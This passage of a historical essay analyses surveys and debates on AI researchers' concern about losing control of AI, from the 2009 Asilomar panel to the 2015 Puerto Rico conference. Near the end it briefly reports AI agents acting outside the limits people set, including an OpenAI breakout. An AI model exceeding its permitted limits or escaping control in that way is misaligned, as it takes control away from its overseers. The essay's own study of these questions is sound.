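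According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned even if private companies developed it, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms existed. These views on policy are stronger than any in the open letter, which did not cover ownership, although nobody asked AI researchers the same questions in 2009 or 2015.

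### Surveys before the open letter

Two small polls from around the time of the 2009 panel asked about human-level AI and got almost opposite results. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, most of whom expected human-level AI within a few decades.

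The difference is most likely due to the audiences. People who attend a conference on building human-level AI generally believe it can be built soon. The Dartmouth meeting attracted people with a wider range of interests, including some who did not work on AI.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, another philosopher, ran the first large survey to ask about the dangers of advanced AI as well as when it might arrive. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they invited 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of those invited, 170 (31%) replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

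The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing by 2040, the figure Bostrom presented in San Juan, and a 90% chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Slate Star Codex reported this last result as 75% of researchers believing that superintelligence would follow. That is a different claim, because researchers could all put the probability at 75% without any of them being certain.

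Slate Star Codex also pointed out that people who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this, but their choice of groups was also a problem. Participants in the conferences on general AI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, more than any other group, while only 10% of the Greek association's members answered. The combined median therefore depends heavily on how many enthusiasts were in the sample.

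### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he polled the Fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for their work and who are probably the closest match to the 2009 panel in seniority. He wrote to 193 of them, and 80 replied. He asked a single question, which was when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it:

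| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

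In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only about timing and had inferred a lack of concern from the answers. Russell was a good counterexample, since he had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell compared the inference to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

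They also argued that Etzioni's figures were consistent with Bostrom's, and a rough calculation supports this. Someone who gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, and then allowed up to 30 years for superintelligence, would probably expect superintelligence between 2040 and 2070. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could therefore have given the same answer that Etzioni presented as refuting that survey.

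Müller and Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity. Russell and Dafoe reported that more than half of the most cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers surveyed had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. "Bad on balance" also covers much milder outcomes than losing control of AI, such as lasting mass unemployment.

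The answer matters here mainly because those researchers gave it before the Future of Life Institute existed and at least a year before the Puerto Rico conference. If they were at all typical, many eminent AI researchers already thought the danger worth taking seriously, and the open letter gave them a chance to express an opinion they had held for some time.

Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his article as an attempt to assess claims about risk with data, but he did not answer Dafoe and Russell's valid objection that a question about dates does not measure concern.

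They were less careful when they suggested that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". His poll had no option for people who were unsure, so a Fellow who thought superintelligence might or might not arrive in a century had to choose between "more than 25 years" and "never".

The poll is still useful evidence about timing. A quarter of the Fellows thought that superintelligence would never arrive, and people who believe that have little reason to worry about losing control of it. The same share of a 25-person group like the 2009 panel would be about six people.

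### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The best series of surveys began in 2016. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. This was a much better sample than any earlier one because they invited everyone who had published there, whatever their interest in the future of AI.

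They also asked about the intelligence explosion, presenting respondents with the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought the argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, 29% thought it likely, and 21% gave it about an even chance. A committee divided in these proportions could honestly report "overall skepticism", as the 2009 panel did, even if nearly a third of its members thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct.

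Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and, with far more people, in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey. The table compares the main surveys. Its fourth column gives dates for human-level AI, except in Etzioni's case, but the definitions vary. Grace and colleagues meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much more demanding standard than being able to do most professions at a typical human level.

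| Survey | People invited | Replies | Even chance by | Answer about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 in four groups | 170 (31%) | 2040 | Over half of the most cited researchers: at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 193 AAAI Fellows | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence: mostly after 2041 or never | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
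| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | About 4,300 authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | About 2060 | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | Median 5% |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | AAAI's community | 475 (rate not given) | No date reported | 70% against halting AGI research until it is fully safe |

Grace and colleagues asked similar groups of AI researchers the same questions over seven years, so their surveys are the closest thing to a fair test of whether views in the field changed. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems appeared, the date by which respondents expected human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5% throughout the seven years.

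Support for safety research changed much more. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. That share rose to 69% in 2022 and about 70% in 2023, even though society was already giving the subject far more attention. Similarly, by 2015 Horvitz and Selman supported more research without having become noticeably more pessimistic.

These figures deserve some caution because nearly four fifths of the people invited in 2016 did not reply. The true share in favour of giving safety research more priority could have been anywhere from 10%, if all the nonrespondents were against it, to 89%, if all were for it. Both extremes are very unlikely, but a moderate difference between people who answer such surveys and people who ignore them could account for a good part of the 48%.

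Question wording also had a large effect on the forecasts. In 2016, some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the corresponding figure was 122 years. Machines that can do every task better can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together.

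The estimates of risk have a similar flaw. In 2022 the median respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group, asked about the chance of this happening specifically because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. When a few extra words can double an estimate, a change of five percentage points from one year to the next would be poor evidence that researchers had changed their minds.

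### Why there is no baseline for 2009

No survey can show how far the field moved from the 2009 panel's position, because nobody asked a broad sample of AI researchers about loss of control that year. The panel published no probabilities or dates that later researchers could compare with their own results. Baum and the Goertzels surveyed 21 people in 2009, but these respondents were enthusiasts for general AI. Comparing them with the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2016 would implausibly suggest that AI researchers had become much less optimistic about human-level AI during the rise of deep learning.

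The makeup of the field also changed. Thousands of students took up machine learning after 2012, when deep learning began to produce impressive results, and they were a large part of the field by the time Grace and colleagues surveyed it. If these newcomers were more worried than older researchers, average concern would have risen even if no one changed their mind.

Even the surveys by Grace and colleagues began too late to measure how views changed between the 2009 and 2015 meetings. The first took place in 2016, more than a year after the open letter. Müller and Bostrom conducted their survey between the two meetings, but they did not repeat it with the same groups.

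### The panel's expectations and what happened

The 2009 panel's predictions about crime were its most accurate. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz expanded on its warning about malware that studies people, imagining programs that would experiment to improve their skills and then attack their victims' finances. In the 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell listed AI-driven cybercrime as a threat that needed immediate attention. One of their examples was romance fraud in which AI changes the scammer's face during a live video call. The scientists at Asilomar had foreseen a very similar kind of fraud using voices.

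By November 2026, Wooldridge's panel considered cybersecurity a major area of risk. Constantin reports that it also drew attention to AI systems that had found serious security flaws in code. The 2009 panel had a somewhat different threat in mind, malware that would mainly study people rather than software. But the research it suggested on security and intrusion detection suits both threats.

The panel did much worse on the pace of research, since it did not suggest that AI might speed up AI research. Smith lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI was transforming by 2026, and Wooldridge's panel found that AI was also speeding up scientific research. AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments, so a machine would need these skills to start the feedback loop Good described in 1965.

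Such a loop would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion, as Selman argued. But researchers can no longer take comfort from slow progress, as the 2009 panel did. Wooldridge's panel called the pace of the previous five years unprecedented and wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be. It also warned readers that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it".

AI agents have also acted outside the limits that people set for them, as OpenAI's did in the breakout that Etzioni and Tegmark debated. That breakout fits the 2009 panel's concern about unexpected behaviour in complex systems, though a single case does not refute the panel's doubts about a large-scale loss of control. The research the panel recommended on verifying such systems is far from finished. In 2025 Conitzer and Russell were still asking whether anyone could formally verify a neural network's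 safety or whether the attempt was hopeless.

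## Possible explanations of the difference

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz, gave the best explanation from the time. On 4 January 2015 he told the Puerto Rico conference that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers since the panel met. Most of the reasons he gave concerned technical progress. The difference between 2009 and 2015 may also have come from different participants, a different question, pressure from outside the field, or money.

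### Selman's talk in San Juan

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades AI researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that information about the world would "somehow" reach the program. His example was Stanley, the driverless car with which Sebastian Thrun, one of the 2009 panellists, won a desert race in 2005. Selman described it as driving around "blind". It had lasers and a camera, but it could not recognise most of what it detected. Once machines can see and hear, researchers can apply methods developed over fifty years to the real world, so a single advance could speed up much of the field.

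He also pointed to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but succeeded only with computers and data sets several orders of magnitude larger. He took this as support for roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly that machines will match human abilities once computers are powerful enough. His remaining reasons were data supplied by large numbers of people online, big engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

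Selman thought that human-level AI would take more than bigger computers. He used a test sentence from Oren Etzioni's institute about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table. A program needs common sense to work this out, and Selman listed common sense among the important unknowns.

Selman reported "no consensus" about what to do. Unlike the biologists of 1975, AI researchers could not rely on physical containment. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, which self-driving cars and trading systems also need. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that watches a running system.

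Selman's testimony is valuable, but he cited no survey, and "a good fraction" could mean a fifth of AI researchers or well over half. He also described a change in what researchers expected AI to be able to do, not in whether they expected people to lose control of it. Loss of control did not much worry Selman himself.

### What to look for

The five explanations imply different things about people who attended both meetings, AI researchers who attended neither, and the order of events.

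| Explanation | People at both meetings | AI researchers at neither | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | Expect capable AI sooner than before | Expect it sooner too | Views move after the results of 2012–2014 |
| Different people | Keep their old views | Need not change | The worried participants were worried before anyone invited them |
| A different question | Keep their forecasts but support research | Sceptics support research too | Support can appear at any time, once somebody asks |
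| Outside pressure | Move towards the people giving the warnings | Move in the same direction | Views move after the warnings of 2014 |
| Money and company interest | Move most if they have something to gain | Change little without funding or a company job | Views move after the money arrives |

Only five panellists went to Puerto Rico, but Horvitz, who helped to plan the conference, is useful evidence too.

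### Technical progress

The most famous result behind Selman's account came from ImageNet, a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got five guesses for each picture and made an error if none was right. In 2011 the winner's error rate was about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival method. The winning rate fell to about 12% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. A person who had practised the task made errors on about 5% of the pictures. Sutskever, by then a researcher at Google, attended the Puerto Rico conference.

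Speech recognition improved at about the same time. In a 2012 review, Hinton and colleagues from several laboratories reported that deep networks had reduced the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The old and new systems had learned from the same recordings, so the gain came from the method rather than from extra data.

In December 2013 DeepMind combined perception with learning by trial and error. Its program learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. This was an early example of the integration that Selman expected to be a "game changer".

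All these results came after the 2009 panel and before Selman's talk, so the timing fits this explanation. They also help explain why his own expectations changed. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had written that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, Selman recalled that many people had once thought artificial neurons were much too simple to do what real ones do. He said the "big surprise" of deep learning was that simple neurons seemed to be enough, which helped convince him that human-level AI would eventually arrive.

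But the same results did not persuade everyone. Boden, who had heard Selman's talk, still listed computer vision among the obstacles to human-level AI five months later. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), a New York Times article from that May, Gill Pratt of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described "extraordinary" progress in machine perception over five years but little headway in "cognition", the higher-level processes that a robot needs for planning and real autonomy. Pratt was running a contest that gave rescue robots an hour to do eight tasks that would take a person less than ten minutes. He and Selman agreed about perception but differed over how much else would follow from it.

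Markoff also interviewed Thrun, who had sat on the 2009 panel but did not go to Puerto Rico. Thrun said that technology progresses "by complementing people rather than replacing them". This is closer to a philosophy of engineering than to a forecast, but he did not sound alarmed.

Progress in AI explains worries about control less well than it explains shorter timelines. Better image recognition gives a sceptic a reason to expect capable machines sooner, but it does not show whether those machines would resist correction. In later surveys, machine-learning researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than before but were no more pessimistic about the outcome, which fits this distinction.

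*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, rather than about the technologies themselves. If so, error rates should do little to settle them. Selman's surprise about artificial neurons is a counterexample, since a technical result removed one of the reasons for doubting that human-level AI was possible. The argument fits the dispute over loss of control better, because Selman, Boden and Russell had all seen the same results by 2015 and still disagreed about the danger.

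### Different people

The share of worried people at a meeting can rise because the organisers invite more people who are already worried (selection) or because people who used to be unworried change their minds (conversion). The participant lists make it possible to estimate how much of the increase selection alone could have caused.

Call people "concerned" if they think large-scale loss of control is likely enough to be a serious worry. Suppose that one of the 25 panellists, presumably McAllester, was concerned in 2009, or 4%. The Future of Life Institute's list for Puerto Rico has 77 people, and they fall into three groups:

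- 19 founders and staff of existential-risk and AI-safety organisations. Assume that all of them were concerned.
- 5 returning panellists. Assume that none was concerned in 2009 and that none changed their mind.
- 53 others. Assume that 4% of them were concerned, the same share as on the panel.

If a, b and c are the shares of concerned people in these three groups, in that order, the share for the whole conference is (19a + 5b + 53c) / 77. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.04, this is 21.1 / 77, or 27%. In this example, the share rises from 4% to 27% even though no panellist has changed their mind and the other newcomers are as sceptical as the panel was.

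The result depends on the assumptions, so the table varies them one at a time, except in the fifth row, which changes the assumptions about both the panel and the newcomers.

| Assumptions | Concerned in 2009 | Concerned in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4% | 27% |
| Only half the safety staff are concerned | 4% | 15% |
| 20% of the 53 others are concerned | 4% | 38% |
| 40% of the 53 others are concerned | 4% | 52% |
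| 20% of the panel, of the returning panellists and of the 53 others are concerned | 20% | 40% |
| All five returning panellists change their minds | 4% | 34% |

As the last row shows, the returning panellists could have had little effect on the overall mood. If all five had become concerned, they would have added about six percentage points, whereas inviting the safety organisations added more than twenty. Selection produces a large increase in every row, though its size depends on the other assumptions.

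This does not explain Selman's claim, which was about AI researchers rather than everybody at the conference. Thirty of the 77 participants were AI researchers, including all five returning panellists. If 4% of the other 25 were concerned, that would be one researcher in 30, or 3%, slightly below the share on the 2009 panel. If no panellist had changed their mind, ten of the 25 newcomers would have had to be concerned for the share to reach a third.

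The organisers could have found that many. In May 2015 Slate Star Codex listed ten living AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligence. One of them, McAllester, had been on the 2009 panel. Four others (Russell, Legg, Shanahan and Sutton) were in Puerto Rico, where they made up 13% of the AI researchers. The list probably exaggerates the difference, because people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped with it and would naturally have thought of researchers they knew. It also includes Sutton, who thought it was wrong to try to control superintelligent machines.

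Several people on the list had taken the subject seriously for years. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who attended neither meeting, wrote that he had begun to take the singularity "very seriously" in 2006, partly because of progress in his own field. AAAI could therefore have assembled a more worried panel from within the profession in 2009, and the "overall skepticism" the panel reported resulted partly from whom AAAI chose.

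However, the calculation treats every newcomer as an example of selection, including people who had changed their minds since 2009. Tallinn, for example, counts as a concerned newcomer, although he became convinced of the danger only after the Asilomar meeting. He was not an AI researcher, but some of the researchers in San Juan may have had similar histories. Still, the calculation shows that the greater concern at the conference is not evidence that any panellist had changed their mind.

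Selection also cannot explain why at least eight of the 25 panellists from 2009 signed the open letter early. These were the same people, so either their views or the question must have changed.

### A different question

The difference may have arisen because the 2015 conference asked what research would help, whereas the 2009 panel asked whether fears about AI were justified. If so, the same person should be able to support the research and be sceptical about the fears without having changed their mind.

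In January 2015, Horvitz signed the letter and told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Selman's two answers were just as close together. Of the evidence here, these cases come closest to an experiment, because the people and the date were the same and only the question differed.

Horvitz had reasoned in the same way four years earlier. In a January 2011 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, quoted in part by Slate Star Codex, he compared expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he would not call the singularity ridiculous, and said he had "mixed feelings". Even if some of these scenarios had only a "low, small chance" of happening, he thought the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort to be proactive". The reporter added that Horvitz and other scientists had been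 discussing how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself.

This is essentially the home-insurance argument of the 2015 priorities document. Horvitz made it before deep learning won the ImageNet competition, before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and before the Future of Life Institute was founded, so none of those events can have persuaded him to support the research. He may already have held this view in 2009.

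Yann LeCun, who attended neither meeting, took a similar position. He was probably the best-known sceptic in the field, but when asked to clarify his views, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". He wanted precautionary measures and guidelines, and compared them to the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used.

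Selman still separated the two questions in 2017. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said he was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero, and that even a small probability of a very serious outcome deserved attention. He wanted only a subcommunity of AI researchers to work on it.

The change of question is the best explanation of the panellists' signatures, but it is incomplete, because AAAI had also asked its 2009 panel what people could do in advance. The panel answered with only a few general recommendations, perhaps partly because nobody had yet turned the long-term worries into many technical problems.

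The wording of the letter also obscured a real disagreement. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, argued that sceptics and believers differed mainly over when to start preparing. He thought the right time to start depended on whether people could deal with the problem when it arose, or whether AI would improve so fast that they would have no time. This is a version of the dispute about Good's intelligence explosion.

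### Bostrom's book and the warnings of 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued more fully than any earlier work that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control, and that researchers needed to solve this problem before anyone built one. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August, two months before his own warning, and Stephen Hawking's warning followed in December. Bill Gates's remark that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned" came in late January 2015, too late to influence the conference or the letter.

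Pressure from outside the field had also helped to prompt the 2009 panel, but it led then to a statement that radical outcomes were unlikely, whereas the pressure of 2014 was followed by a call for research. Outside attention can therefore explain why AI researchers spoke up on both occasions, but it cannot by itself explain why their responses differed.

Press coverage of AI also began to rise steeply in late 2009, about five years before Musk's and Hawking's warnings, so the warnings did not start the rise. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analyzed more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Three paid online workers labeled the hopes and fears in each paragraph. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control grew to more than three times its level in the 1980s.

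These figures are rough. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, and they counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers applied the label. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were wrongly labeled. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, so newspaper readers were not simply becoming frightened.

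Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise, but they noted that it followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. They used that story as an example of an article about loss of control. The panel, which was meant to calm the public, may therefore have added to the pressure that AI researchers felt by 2014.

The warnings affected what panellists said in public, since Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman all tried to calm the discussion in January 2015. But there is no sign that their forecasts moved towards Musk's or Hawking's.

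Alarming publicity may have made some AI researchers more defensive. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning that exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts. Newspapers also tended to report the weakest form of the worry. Markoff described Musk, Hawking and Gates as alarmed about "self-aware machines", although neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's requires a machine to be self-aware. A researcher who knew of the worry only from such articles had good reason to dismiss it.

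There is little direct evidence that *Superintelligence* persuaded AI researchers. Dietterich and Horvitz cited it in October 2015 but remained sceptical of an intelligence explosion. None of the returning panellists seems to have credited the book with changing their mind. Its clearest effect on these events may have been through Musk, who later paid for most of the research grants. The Future of Life Institute already existed when the book came out, so the book did not prompt its founding.

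Slate Star Codex gives a more social account of how the subject became acceptable. When Alexander became interested in it around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, he wrote, the objection became that no real AI experts agreed. On this account, the celebrities changed whose opinion people asked for next, without settling the matter. This is a campaigner's recollection and probably too neat, since many AI experts had already signed the open letter when Gates spoke. But it suggests why the organisers valued those signatures so highly.

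The distinction between outsiders and insiders is not clear-cut. In May 2014 Hawking published a newspaper article about the risks of AI with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, so a leading AI researcher co-wrote one of the most prominent outside warnings. When the Future of Life Institute asked Selman in 2021 how views had changed since the panel, he attributed the change partly to "people like Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark" drawing attention to the concerns, and partly to AI systems starting to work. In 2015 he had mentioned only the second kind of reason.

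Selman may have been polite to his hosts, since Tegmark co-founded the institute that interviewed him. He also misremembered the panel's size, putting it at 30 or 40 people when it had 25. Still, Russell's influence is plausible, because he had explained the danger in the field's own terms. Selman also told the institute that most of the change had come in the previous five years, which would place it after the Puerto Rico conference.

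### Money and company interest

The research grants came too late to explain the early signatures. According to Conn, Musk announced his gift at the end of the conference, after essentially everyone there had signed the letter. A few participants may have guessed that money was coming, since Musk was attending, but that hardly explains why well-funded senior researchers signed.

The grants could still have influenced what researchers did afterwards. Open Philanthropy called the competition the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It contributed partly to keep talented applicants from losing interest in the subject after a rejection. But it thought other funders would probably have supported some of the winning projects anyway. The grants for those projects gave a new label to work that researchers already wanted to do, and may have done the same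 for several of the 2009 panellists.

Company money arrived before the 2015 conference. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million, and Slate Star Codex reports that DeepMind's founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. Facebook had just hired LeCun to run its new AI laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng a few months later. If working for a company made people more worried about AI, or more willing to say so, LeCun and Ng should have been among the worried, but they were two of the most prominent sceptics. DeepMind's founders took the danger more seriously, but Legg had done so before DeepMind existed.

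A company might want its researchers to sign a mild letter so that it looks responsible, or to play down the danger because it fears regulation. Since company interests could explain either response, they don't explain much about why researchers gave one and not the other.

Commercial interest in AI probably influenced researchers more as evidence than as an incentive. Selman told Conn in 2017 that he had always viewed AI as "a fairly academic discipline" with "no direct societal impact", and that this was changing rapidly. In 2021 he said it had seemed premature in 2009 to ask what would happen if AI systems started to work and people began to use them. Large investments by Google and Facebook gave AI researchers a practical reason to ask that question, including those who received none of the money.

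He was probably exaggerating how academic the field had seemed, since Horvitz and Selman had noted its growing practical use in 2009. But the investments of 2013 and 2014 were much larger and went to laboratories such as DeepMind that openly hoped to build general intelligence.

By 2021 Selman thought that commercial success could also work against safety. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI systems might become so useful and valuable that people would give less attention to aligning them with human values.
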